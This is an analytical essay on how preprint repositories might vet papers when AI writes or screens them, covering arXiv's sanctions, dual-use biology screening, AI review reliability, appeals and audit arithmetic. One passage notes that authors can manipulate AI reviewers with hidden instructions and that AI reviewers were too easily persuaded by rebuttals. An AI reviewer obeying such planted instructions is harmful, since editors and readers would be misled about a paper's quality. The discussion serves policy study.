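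The risk to a careful researcher can add up. Suppose she signs ten papers a year, each with four co-authors, and each co-author has a one in 500 chance of leaving an invented reference in any given paper. The chance that at least one of her papers contains such a reference is

1 − (499/500)^40

or about 8 percent a year.

arXiv has answered part of the objection. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that it would not suspend a whole collaboration of thousands, and would rely on the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper. Joint responsibility also applies only to people who agreed to be listed. If someone adds an author without her knowledge, arXiv treats that as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions involved. A team of 30 may still be too small to have internal procedures of this kind.

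Kovanovic weakens his own case when he suggests that AI can look up every reference in a paper and a person can then check the suspicious ones. If a co-author can do this in minutes before signing, it seems fair to expect it of her. arXiv's ban doesn't cover a colleague's faulty measurement that she had no way to check, and suspending her for that would be much less fair.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) cites a study, co-written by arXiv's founder, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four repositories in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, expects thousands of offending papers a year on arXiv alone. Staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals. If they pursue only a few, most careless authors will face little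 risk of a ban.

Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban because she thinks it mainly targets paper mills. But as The Next Web points out, the rule won't catch someone who uses a model to invent plausible data and then tidies up the text.

Posting bans don't work on an AI author. A researcher who can't post for a year loses readers and perhaps priority for a discovery, but the operator of a suspended agent only has to set up another one, unless the repository knows who the operator is. A repository that stops requiring the author's signature therefore gives up its main way of punishing carelessness.

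### What an error costs

The case for the repository's signature depends on what happens after a bad paper gets through. The table compares three documents that need a professional's signature with three kinds of preprint.

| Document | Who is harmed by an error | Can users check it before relying on it? | Can someone undo it? | Who can face sanctions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | The client, the other side and the court | Yes, they can look up the citations | Usually, before judgment or on appeal | The lawyer, and usually the firm |
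| Prescription | The patient | Rarely, though a pharmacist may catch a mistake | Not once the drug has done harm | The prescriber |
| Bridge drawing | People on the bridge | Another engineer can, but the public can't | Only before construction or collapse | The engineer |
| Mathematics preprint | Researchers who build on it | Yes, though it may take weeks | Yes, with a corrected version | The authors |
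| Clinical preprint | Patients, if doctors act on it | Only partly, because the trial is out of sight | The paper can be corrected, but not the treatment | The authors, through employers or medical boards |
| Dual-use biology preprint | Possibly a great many people | Checking doesn't help, since a correct method is the danger | No, because copies remain | The authors, but perhaps not the person who misuses it |

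A preprint usually doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A judge has to rule on a motion, and a builder will follow an engineer's drawing, but a mathematician who doubts a lemma can put the paper aside. If the lemma is wrong, the author can post a new version, as OpenAI did with 14 of its manuscripts. Readers lose time but suffer no injury that requires compensation.

For mathematics preprints and many computational papers, most of the functions that sign-off serves in the professions either fall to the author or aren't needed. Posting a worthless paper of either kind is a small mistake that readers can correct, so requiring a person to prevent every such mistake seems excessive.

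A refusal does bind the author, since she can't post the paper on that repository. But she can often post it elsewhere, and her loss is a stronger reason to let her appeal than to have a person approve every paper.

### Readers who act on preprints

The argument that posting a paper obliges nobody to rely on it holds only if readers check the paper or wait for others to do so. Researchers in the same field can often check it themselves, but clinicians, journalists, policymakers and AI systems may act on it before anyone has checked it.

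During the pandemic, waiting also had drawbacks. Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, counts about 25,000 covid-19 papers on the two servers, including clinical trials and vaccine research. He quotes Anthony Fauci, then the US president's chief medical adviser, as saying that "you have to pay attention" to preprint servers because they provide good information quickly. The chief scientist of the World Health Organization also welcomed them.

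A doctor who changes a treatment because of a preprint is still responsible for that decision, but this protects the patient only if the doctor can judge the evidence. A busy doctor can notice that a trial was small, but she is no more likely than a moderator to find out whether it took place. She might be more cautious if she knew that no person had looked at the paper.

A news story can reach far more people than a later correction. Fiona Fox, who heads Britain's Science Media Centre, writes in *what should press officers advise on preprints during a pandemic?* that scientists keen on preprints had neglected how preprints affect the way science reaches the public, especially in medicine. Reporters also have to know what each repository checks. The Open Notebook's *Problems with Preprints* (2020), a guide for science journalists, cites a count of 44 preprint platforms for biology and medicine,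 and few reporters will know the rules of them all.

Average readership understates the risk because readers concentrate on new and surprising papers, which are also the ones that newspapers cover and officials ask about. Sever's figures of 8 million views a month and somewhat more than 200,000 papers come to about 40 views per paper a month, so a typical error that someone corrects within a month would mislead few people.

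AI systems also read preprints, and they may not check them at all. openRxiv reports growing automated access to its preprints. A model answering a patient's question could repeat a finding without mentioning that it came from a preprint or checking whether the preprint was later withdrawn. A research agent could base further papers on it. Repositories can reduce this risk by putting a paper's vetting status and any withdrawal notice in the same file as its text, so that software can't easily fetch the text without them.

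Even specialists may treat posting as a form of approval. Richardson told Times Higher Education that in computer science, arXiv is arguably taking over from journals and conferences, so having a paper there can confer status. arXiv disclaims any warranty, but a hiring committee may still count the paper in a candidate's favor.

These examples support extra care with clinical papers. They don't show that requiring a moderator's approval would have stopped the errors, since a moderator can't verify a trial either. But a moderator can recognise that people might act on a paper before anyone has checked it, and hold it for fuller review.

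### Research that is dangerous to post

A paper can be dangerous if it is wrong. For example, a false report that a vaccine causes a serious illness can put people off the vaccine. An accurate paper can also be dangerous, such as one that explains how to make a virus spread more easily. Research that could be misused to cause serious harm is called dual-use research.

bioRxiv screens for both. Its staff check whether a submission is research and within scope, and software looks for plagiarism. Then a volunteer scientist, called an Affiliate, considers whether the paper reports biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. Staff discuss any paper that raises concern, with the founders or outside advisers if necessary. bioRxiv (2022) reported that screening usually took 24 to 48 hours and that about 5 percent of submissions failed to meet its criteria.

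In The BMJ's *Pandemic preprints* (2021), the founders of medRxiv write that they decline some papers regardless of quality, including those that might threaten biosecurity, endanger individuals or undermine vital public health measures. Their reason is that the conclusions could turn out to be wrong, and they cite the loss of public confidence in the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. They recommend that authors submit such papers to a journal, where experts can evaluate them before publication.

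That reasoning works for a vaccine scare but not for dual-use research. A referee who confirms that a dangerous method works makes the paper more useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. Peer review reduces this danger only if the journal also considers whether to publish the details.

The pandemic led the founders to loosen some of their rules and tighten others. They had declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But many laboratories were already studying SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes covid-19, and doctors needed to know about new variants, so the servers began posting studies of the virus after screening them for dual-use risks. They still declined similar studies of other pathogens.

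The screeners became stricter about papers on covid-19 treatments. Many authors had used only computer models to predict that a substance would work against the disease, and the substances ranged from herbal remedies to dangerous chemicals. The screeners couldn't check the calculations in depth, so they accepted these papers only if the authors had also tested the substance in the laboratory or in living subjects.

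The founders tended to recommend peer review first for papers on vaccine side effects, particularly early in the vaccination campaign. The drawback is that news of a real side effect would reach doctors later. The founders acknowledged that critics could call the policy contrary to their mission, and asked readers whether it was the right decision.

In all three examples, the best decision depended on facts outside the paper, such as how many laboratories already had the virus. An AI system could have applied the new rules, but people had to notice that circumstances had changed and decide which risk was worse.

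Taking down a dangerous paper or punishing its author can't undo the disclosure. Sever lists biosecurity among the grounds for removing a paper from bioRxiv, but by the time a paper is removed, readers may have saved copies and AI developers may have collected the text for training.

Holding a harmless paper for a few days does much less harm than posting a dangerous one. If posting a dangerous paper is 1,000 times as bad, a repository should hold any paper with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. Nearly all the papers it holds will be harmless, so it needs someone who can review them quickly and release the harmless ones.

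### AI screening for dual-use research

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested how AI might find such papers. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, techniques and related terms, which left 2,361 papers. The language model GPT-4.1 then scored the most recent 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, three times each. The researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria.

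bioRxiv had already posted all 232. That doesn't show that its screeners made 232 mistakes, because no experts checked the flags on a large scale. One flagged paper examined how bat coronaviruses might spread to other species, which public health agencies have good reason to study.

The scores also varied between runs. On a standard measure of agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 depending on the criterion. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Scores also differed between models. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-matched papers an average score of 1.16, while an open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19. A threshold chosen for one model could therefore let through most of the papers it was meant to hold if the other model did the scoring.

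Both models received only titles and abstracts, but the details that make a method usable are normally in the body of the paper. Sharma and colleagues also change the names of several criteria between parts of their paper, so it is hard to tell which dangers GPT-4.1 rated consistently.

This is a poor basis for letting a model decide alone, but it suggests that human experts would have time to make the decisions. If GPT-4.1 flagged the same share of all 2,361 papers, it would flag about 550 in two years, or 23 a month. An expert who spent an hour on each would need about three working days a month to cover all of bioRxiv. The shortage of human checkers hardly applies to dual-use research, because openRxiv already has dedicated human experts screen it, including work done entirely on computers.

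The harder problem is papers that the filter never sends to an expert. Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that had matched no keywords, and their average score was close to zero. But even if all 500 were harmless, as many as 0.6 percent of the other unmatched papers, or about 300, could be dangerous. A list of known pathogens is especially likely to miss new proteins or genetic sequences that an AI system designed.

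A paper that one repository carefully rejects can also be posted on another. Having several independent repositories helps authors with unusual ideas, but it also makes dangerous papers harder to stop. If five repositories each catch 90 percent of bad papers, an author who tries all five has a 41 percent chance of getting a bad paper posted. That chance is tolerable if the paper is merely worthless, but not if it is dangerous.

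Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science* reports that two Oxford researchers, Smith and Sandbrink, have suggested that repositories coordinate. If one repository flagged a paper as potentially concerning, the others could agree not to post it before peer review. They thought this feasible because there were only a few prominent repositories. But a small AI-only site that accepts biology papers could defeat the agreement by staying outside it, however few papers it posts. Sever made a similar point about publishing in general, warning that "everything can get published somewhere".

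### Whether judgement has to stay human

Some objections to AI vetting would apply even to a model that made fewer mistakes than people. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath argues in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* (2026) that a reviewer does more than find errors. A peer knows the field's disputes, understands what the author is trying to do and cares whether the finding is true. Language models have no stake in the answer and "cannot be embarrassed to be wrong".

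Bhardwaj also worries about accountability. An author can question a human reviewer and try to change her mind. If a model's output determines whether a paper is accepted, the editor, the publisher and the model's supplier can each deny responsibility for the decision. He would let AI help with paperwork, but thinks only a peer can decide whether a paper belongs in a field's shared conversation.

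Most reviewers are anonymous, which weakens his argument about embarrassment. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, 2025) cites an ecology journal where only 5.6 percent of reviewers signed their reports when given the option. An anonymous reviewer may still feel embarrassed in front of the editor, but the public never learns who was wrong.

Nor are models impossible to persuade. The response letters in aiXiv's tests suggest that they may be too easy to persuade.

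Bhardwaj's point about disclaimed decisions is stronger. AiraXiv does something similar in its terms, which make readers responsible for evaluating papers and state that its AI reviews are not publication decisions. A company could answer the objection by accepting responsibility for its system's verdicts, as IDx did for its diagnoses, but no AI-only repository described here has done so.

Human moderation also lacks much of what Bhardwaj wants to protect. arXiv's moderators send no reports and may spend 30 seconds on a paper, which leaves little room for a conversation between peers. If posting only makes a paper available, that conversation can start afterwards. His argument is stronger in fields where being on arXiv already counts as recognition.

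Porsdam Mann and colleagues are much friendlier to AI. They argue that it can responsibly help with tasks such as finding errors and drafting comments, but that the human reviewer must remain fully accountable for the report. Complete automation, they write, "was never the goal". They give several reasons for keeping people in charge:

- Models may undervalue ideas that depart from what they saw in training.
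- Authors can manipulate models with hidden instructions.
- Researchers learn to judge evidence by reviewing other people's work.
- Many academics distrust AI reviews. In a 2025 survey of 5,229 academics by the journal Nature, 52 percent thought it never appropriate for a reviewer to base a report on AI output without disclosing it.

These reasons are weaker for preprint moderation. A moderator who glances at abstracts learns little about judging evidence, and an AI-only repository that labels its papers is transparent. Manipulation and unfamiliar ideas remain serious problems, as the tests of rewritten papers showed.

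Porsdam Mann and colleagues also give the best argument against their own position. They insist on comparing AI with actual human reviewers, not ideal ones. In one experiment they cite, reviewers found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16 percent found none. They add that biases are easier to measure and correct in a model than in people.

By that standard, we should also require evidence that giving a human the final say helps. If a model alone made fewer mistakes than a model with a human supervisor, accountability would be the main reason left for keeping the supervisor. Porsdam Mann and colleagues don't test this comparison, but they acknowledge that supervisors tend to defer to machines. To counter this, they suggest training, displaying the model's confidence, and giving reviewers information instead of a recommended verdict.

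According to a blog post about their paper, *Should a language model review your paper?* (2026), editors probably couldn't tell whether anyone followed such advice. The post says a requirement that use be "supervised" is easy to write but hard to enforce, because an overworked reviewer can let a model draft the whole report and then skim it. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* describes forthcoming research that proposes replacing this hidden use with AI tools that journals control. Journals could then at least see what the model wrote and what the reviewer changed.

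Supervising AI also saves less time in moderation than in peer review. Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate that a reviewer might correct an AI draft in a couple of hours, when writing a report from scratch would take many more. A moderator who already decides in 30 seconds would need about as long to check a model's recommendation, so AI saves her time only on the papers she doesn't look at.

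## Standards, appeals and audits when no person approves each paper

In an AI-only repository, whoever chooses the model, writes the prompt and sets the threshold controls what gets posted. Authors and readers need a way to question those choices, and someone has to find and reverse the resulting mistakes.

### Who sets the standard

Software settings can contain a lot of editorial policy. *Preprints.ai*, a post by Hahnel, describes a service of the same name that grades preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv. Each paper gets a letter from A to E for integrity and a number from 5 to 1 for novelty. Nine AI agents review each paper, and if any one of them recommends rejection, the paper's integrity score can't exceed 0.42. This cap is set in the program, whereas a journal's editorial board would probably want to discuss a rule that gave every referee so much power.

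The service also uses journals' decisions to adjust its agents. If it gives a preprint a low novelty score and a leading journal later publishes the paper, the software treats the difference as an error. It then gives less weight to agents with a poor record, and may add a note to their prompts about which way they tend to err. Hahnel does this because language models otherwise praise almost everything. But it makes the journals' preferences the standard, including any reluctance to publish unusual work.

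The companies that make the models have influence too. King, whose study with Worthington found AI reviews better than human ones, asked in Times Higher Education, "should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" Neither company would rule on individual papers, but the way they train a model affects which papers it rates as convincing or original, and a repository's prompt can only partly override that. OpenAI also has a stake in what counts as good science because it now releases mathematics papers by the hundred. If it sent them to a repository that used OpenAI models as reviewers, it would indirectly be refereeing its own work. A repository could avoid this by using another company's model, although models from different companies make many of the same errors.

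In his newsletter, Musgrave describes a related worry among some critics that a prompt fixes in place whatever opinions dominate a discipline when AI vetting begins. For example, a political science prompt might require each paper to identify a cause and measure its effect. That is a fair requirement for a study of voter turnout, but a paper on the history of an idea would fail it. After a few years, fewer people might write such papers.

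Even checks that only advise human reviewers can change where authors put their effort, according to *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026). Once authors know that a tool rewards preregistration or robustness tests, they focus on those signals and neglect theory and exploratory work, which earn no credit. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could make science more uniform, and Nesseler (2026) makes the same prediction in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*.

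However, outsiders can read a published prompt but not a moderator's private reasoning. By reading aiXiv's voting prompt, they can tell that it is much stricter than the standard its team describes. They could not find a similar contradiction between two arXiv moderators. A repository can also rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. The critics' fear that today's views will win permanently therefore seems exaggerated, provided that someone outside the dominant group has a say in the rewriting.

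Outsiders can't tell the standard from the prompt alone, though. With the same prompt, one of aiXiv's models accepted every revised paper and another accepted none. They would also need to know the exact model, the threshold, and how the gate decided on a set of test papers. Slides from EIFL, a nonprofit that works with libraries, give similar advice from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which is that a journal should disclose its tools, validate them and have people check their results. An AI-only repository can do the first two for every paper, but it can have people check only a sample.

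### When the model changes

An AI vetting service can give the same paper different grades even if nobody changes the service. Hahnel writes that "if the system can't reproduce its own grades, nobody should trust them", and aims for the same grade on more than 70 percent of papers when the service assesses them again. A service that only just met this target would still give nearly 30 percent of papers a different grade the second time.

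Replacing the model could change many more decisions. If a repository used AIPR, the tool that scored papers submitted to ICLR, with a threshold of 67, and a new version gave every paper three points less, the effect would be the same as raising the old threshold to 70. The share of good papers refused, judging by ICLR's decisions, would rise from 12 to 33 percent. A paper submitted before the change might be accepted and an equally good one submitted afterward refused, without their authors knowing why.

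To prevent this, a repository can keep a fixed set of papers with agreed decisions and test each new model on them before switching to it. If the scores have moved, the operators can reset the threshold. They can also publish how many decisions changed and have people read those papers. This works best if the old model remains available for comparison. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, so a repository that wants to rerun old decisions has a good reason to use an open-weight model, which it can store and run itself. The drawback is that authors can run the model too, and revise a paper until it passes.

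### Reasons and appeals

An AI gate can give reasons for every refusal with almost no extra work, which arXiv's volunteers can't. A useful explanation would name the rule, quote the offending passage and describe what would fix the problem. An author can check and answer "the theorem on page 4 appears in this earlier paper", but not "insufficient originality". A model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict, so specific claims that a person can confirm are much more useful than a fluent paragraph. A repository could leave out scores and general advice on presentation, so that people who submit worthless papers get less help with their next try.

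To appeal a decision, an author needs to know the reasons for it. According to arXiv's help page *Appealing a moderation decision*, authors must describe the paper's content in detail and explain why moderators should reconsider it. Appellate moderators then decide, usually within two weeks. Because arXiv gives no detailed feedback on the original decision, an author may have to guess which objection to answer.

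TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for online platform moderators, explains that an appeal can closely copy the original review. This keeps decisions consistent, but if the original process caused the error, the appeal may well repeat it. Giving the second reviewer more information helps, but costs more. For an AI gate, sending the paper back to the same model is the cheapest appeal and probably the least useful. A person who hears the appeal should read the paper and the author's reply before seeing the model's verdict, and must have the power to overturn that verdict.

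The work is manageable if most refusals go unchallenged. In the earlier example of 40,000 submissions, the gate refused 5,400 papers, including 1,800 sound ones. Suppose authors appeal 80 percent of the wrong refusals and 30 percent of the right ones, and each appeal takes ten minutes. Moderators would then spend 420 hours a month on 2,520 appeals, about an eighth of the time it would take to check every submission for five minutes. Even if they decided every appeal correctly, 360 sound papers would stay out because their authors did not appeal.

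If every refused author appealed, the work would rise to 900 hours. A Reddit community of more than 29 million users tried to reduce its appeals workload by asking people for more information before a moderator would read their appeal. Over four months, moderators saw only 30 percent of initial appeals but granted roughly as many as they otherwise would have, so the extra step apparently deterred mostly people with weak cases. It would be much less effective against automated research agents, which can fill in any form with almost no effort, so a repository might have to limit appeals per verified person instead.

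Some decisions are serious enough that a person should make them, not just review them after someone complains. An AI-only repository could let software reject a paper but have people decide whether to penalize its author, as arXiv does with its one-year ban.

### Correction after posting

Appeals do nothing about bad papers that get in. An AI-only repository also needs a way for readers to report problems and someone who can withdraw a paper or note a concern on its listing, as arXiv can.

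Reader reports are slow for papers that few people open. Suppose a worthless preprint gets 40 views a month and one viewer in 200 would bother to report it. The chance of at least one report in the first month is

1 − (199/200)^40

or about 18 percent. A paper with 2,000 views would almost certainly get one, so reports work best where an error reaches the most people. A person should decide what to do about them. If software took down any paper with enough complaints, rivals could organise the complaints.

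An automated gate has an advantage over a human moderator if it keeps good records. Suppose someone discovers that the model misread a common notation and rejected papers because of it. If the repository has stored the model version, prompt, score and reasons for each decision, it can find every affected paper, invite the authors to resubmit and correct the whole group at once. A moderator who discovered that he had misunderstood a method for three years would struggle to list the papers he had declined.

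### How many decisions to audit

To learn how often the gate is wrong, a repository can have people recheck randomly chosen decisions. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random decisions contain no error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an audit of n decisions finds no errors, the repository can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of finding no errors. The table is based on an assumed ten minutes per decision.

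| Decisions audited, no errors found | Error rate is below | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Finding errors raises the limit. One error in 300 decisions puts it at about 1.6 percent, and three put it at about 2.6 percent.

Refusals and acceptances need separate audits. A random sample of 300 of the 40,000 decisions in the example would include only about 40 refusals. Even if the audit found no errors among them, up to 7.5 percent of all refusals could still be wrong. Auditing refusals also finds sound papers whose authors never appealed.

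The arithmetic assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only a share s of the errors, n clean audits show that the error rate is below about 3/(s × n). If s is one half, 300 clean audits show that the rate is below 2 percent, not 1 percent. For a well-written report of a trial that never took place, s may be close to zero, and auditing the text of more papers will not help. Auditors who see the machine's verdict first may also defer to it, which lowers s further.

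### Rare dangers

Three hundred audits a month are affordable, and a limit of 1 percent is probably low enough for worthless papers. That limit is far too high for a serious harm that occurs once in 10,000 papers. A month of 40,000 submissions would contain about four such papers, and a random audit of 300 would have only a 3 percent chance of including any of them.

Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean audits, or three quarters of a month's submissions. A repository that did this every month would restore most of the human checking that the gate was supposed to replace. At 300 audits a month, it would need more than eight years. By then it would have changed the model many times, so the early audits would have tested a gate that was no longer in use. An audit after posting also comes too late to stop a dangerous method from spreading.

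Dangerous papers therefore need a targeted check before posting. Suppose a filter holds 1 percent of submissions for review, including 90 percent of the dangerous ones. Specialists would read 400 papers a month and find three or four dangerous ones. Random monthly samples of the same size would include a dangerous paper about once every two years.

The repository also has to measure what the filter misses, and random audits can't do this, for the same reason. It can instead submit harmless test papers that resemble dangerous ones. If it submits 30 and the filter holds them all, the 3/n rule implies that the filter misses fewer than 10 percent of papers like these. Specialists should keep writing new tests, because a filter can catch familiar dangers and still miss one its builders didn't anticipate.

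### Faster posting for traceable papers

Several proposals would keep people involved but use them more selectively than arXiv does. Avasthi (2026) wants arXiv to post papers quickly if their claims link to data, code and other records that readers can inspect, and to look more closely at the rest. She proposed this as an alternative to arXiv's cap of two papers a month, the day after the cap took effect.

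She mainly objects that arXiv has limited the research it accepts to what its volunteers have time for, when it could have built tools to handle more. She points out that submissions were growing long before anyone worried about agents writing papers. She also thinks the cap affects the wrong people. A paper mill can get round it by rotating uploaders, while a laboratory with three finished papers after two years of work has to wait. Because declined papers count towards the limit, careful authors may also hold back anything a moderator might dislike.

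Avasthi also defends small and unfinished work, because a single figure with its data, or an analysis that led nowhere, can save another laboratory months of work. She thinks that by asking for complete and polished papers, arXiv is making a decision that preprint servers were supposed to leave to authors. She sees the cap as part of a trend that began with arXiv's 2025 rule on reviews and position papers.

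Her criticism of the cap is convincing on fairness, but some of the tools she wants don't exist yet, which is partly why arXiv calls the cap a stopgap. She assumes that honest researchers produce a trail of records anyway, while faking one convincingly for many papers is much harder. That is true of records held by a hospital or sequencing centre, but less true of files on the author's own computer. Her proposal would also send philosophers, who have no data to attach, and doctors who aren't allowed to share theirs to the slow queue through no fault of their own.

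Fast posting could still save moderators a lot of time. If 60 percent of 40,000 papers qualified and moderators spent five minutes on each of the others, they would need about 1,330 hours a month. Split among 205 moderators, that is 6.5 hours each, compared with the ten hours a month Wijers spent at half an hour a day. arXiv would have to pay for storing files and rerunning at least some code, and people would have to audit the fast queue in case paper mills learned to attach plausible records. Authors would be responsible for their papers, but arXiv would still have to answer for the rule that let some of them through unread.

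### A dossier for editors

King and Worthington suggest that journals replace routine human reviews with AI reviews. A journal would publish an official prompt, which the author would run on her paper before submitting. She would then send the editor the paper, the AI review, and a letter explaining where she disagrees with the review. The editor could order another AI review with a private prompt, and ask human reviewers for help with difficult cases. King told Times Higher Education to imagine a review process that takes a week and a half.

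The public prompt lets authors fix problems early. Turner recounts that Paul Bloom, a journal editor who had made a half-serious proposal of this kind, tried an AI review on a paper he had already submitted. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had run the review before submitting. The private prompt exists because authors will keep revising until their paper passes the public one. It offers limited protection if both prompts go to the same model, since wording that gets a favorable review under one prompt may also get one under the other. Musgrave noted that King and Worthington's own paper came without the record of AI criticisms and replies that they recommend to others.

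Authors would pay most of the cost, which is small. An AI review at AAAI-26 cost less than a dollar. The main constraint is the editor's time. If reading a dossier took 15 minutes, reading 40,000 dossiers a month would take 10,000 hours, or about 49 hours a month for each of arXiv's 205 moderators. The design therefore suits a journal, or the small group of papers a repository holds for a closer look.

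The editor answers for the decision. Turner thinks this is essential, because deciding whether a paper is important enough for a journal means judging what a field should read. That argument applies less to arXiv, which doesn't choose papers by importance. UC Davis describes a similar plan in which authors have a right to respond, human reviewers keep the final judgement, and journals use AI only for tasks they can validate. It also recommends pilot experiments that measure, among other things, how novel or risky work fares.

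### A score for every preprint

Hahnel's service blocks nothing, so a bad score means fewer people read a paper, but it remains available to everyone. Before any model reads a paper, the service uses fixed rules to check for copied images, impossible averages and the odd phrases that paper mills use to disguise plagiarism, such as "bosom malignancy" for breast cancer. These checks take less than two seconds. The nine agents, which run on models from three companies, then review the paper separately and comment on one another's reviews. They can also record a dissent from the final grade.

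A full assessment costs $1.50 to $2.00, so grading arXiv's submissions for September 2026 would have cost about $61,000 to $81,000. Hahnel expects the price to fall to between 50 cents and a dollar.

In a version that journals might use, human experts would review borderline papers, those with low confidence, much disagreement among the agents, or an integrity grade around C. Since C is the middle of the scale, that could be a large share of all papers. Experts also have to check whether the grades are accurate. Hahnel says he needs hundreds of expert judgements across many fields before he can defend the grades, and he doesn't expect experts to volunteer, because they get nothing for it. Until someone pays them, the author is responsible for the paper, and nobody has really shown that the grades are right.

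### Checks that an editor can confirm

A planned journal for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, would at first use AI only to inform the editor. The software would look for serious problems that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake or a standard objection that the author ignored.

If the checks proved accurate, the software could later return a flagged paper to its author before any editor saw it. The author could resubmit it by affirming that she had considered the criticism and fixed whatever was valid. This is a simple substitute for an appeal, because an author who knows that the software is wrong can proceed without waiting for a person. A careless author can affirm this falsely, so the step works mainly for authors who want to get their papers right. The journal's planners acknowledge that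 it shifts work onto authors, which they consider fair only if the flagged problems are consistently real and significant.

Editors and reviewers would still do most of the work and be responsible for the result. Reviewers would see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it didn't influence their first impression. The planners mention a price of about $30 for a specialised report. A small journal can afford this, but at arXiv's volume in September 2026 it would have cost $1.2 million for the month. A small journal also handles few enough papers for its staff to check the software's output by hand, so it is a good place to test the checks.

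### An AI-only archive beside a moderated one

A moderated repository can also stay as it is while an AI-only archive operates beside it. openRxiv could keep its rule that staff make every posting decision, and authors could use the AI-only archive if they wanted faster posting or if an AI agent had written their paper. A person who found a valuable paper there could endorse it for the moderated repository.

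If a quarter of arXiv's 40,000 monthly papers moved to an AI-only archive, arXiv's moderators would save about 830 hours a month, at five minutes per paper. But many authors will keep sending machine-written papers to arXiv, and say little about how they wrote them, as long as a paper there impresses hiring committees more than one in an AI-only archive. An archive with its own readers and a reputation for useful results would attract more of these authors than a rule requiring them to move would.

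The AI-only archive's operators would not have to approve papers, but they would still need people to hear appeals, remove bad papers and audit a sample of decisions. They would also pay for the models. They should answer for the screening system's mistakes, since they alone chose its settings. A clear label on each paper would let readers see which kind of vetting it had received.

But labeling a dangerous paper doesn't make it safer, so the AI-only archive would need the same specialists to screen for dual-use research, or an agreement to share them.
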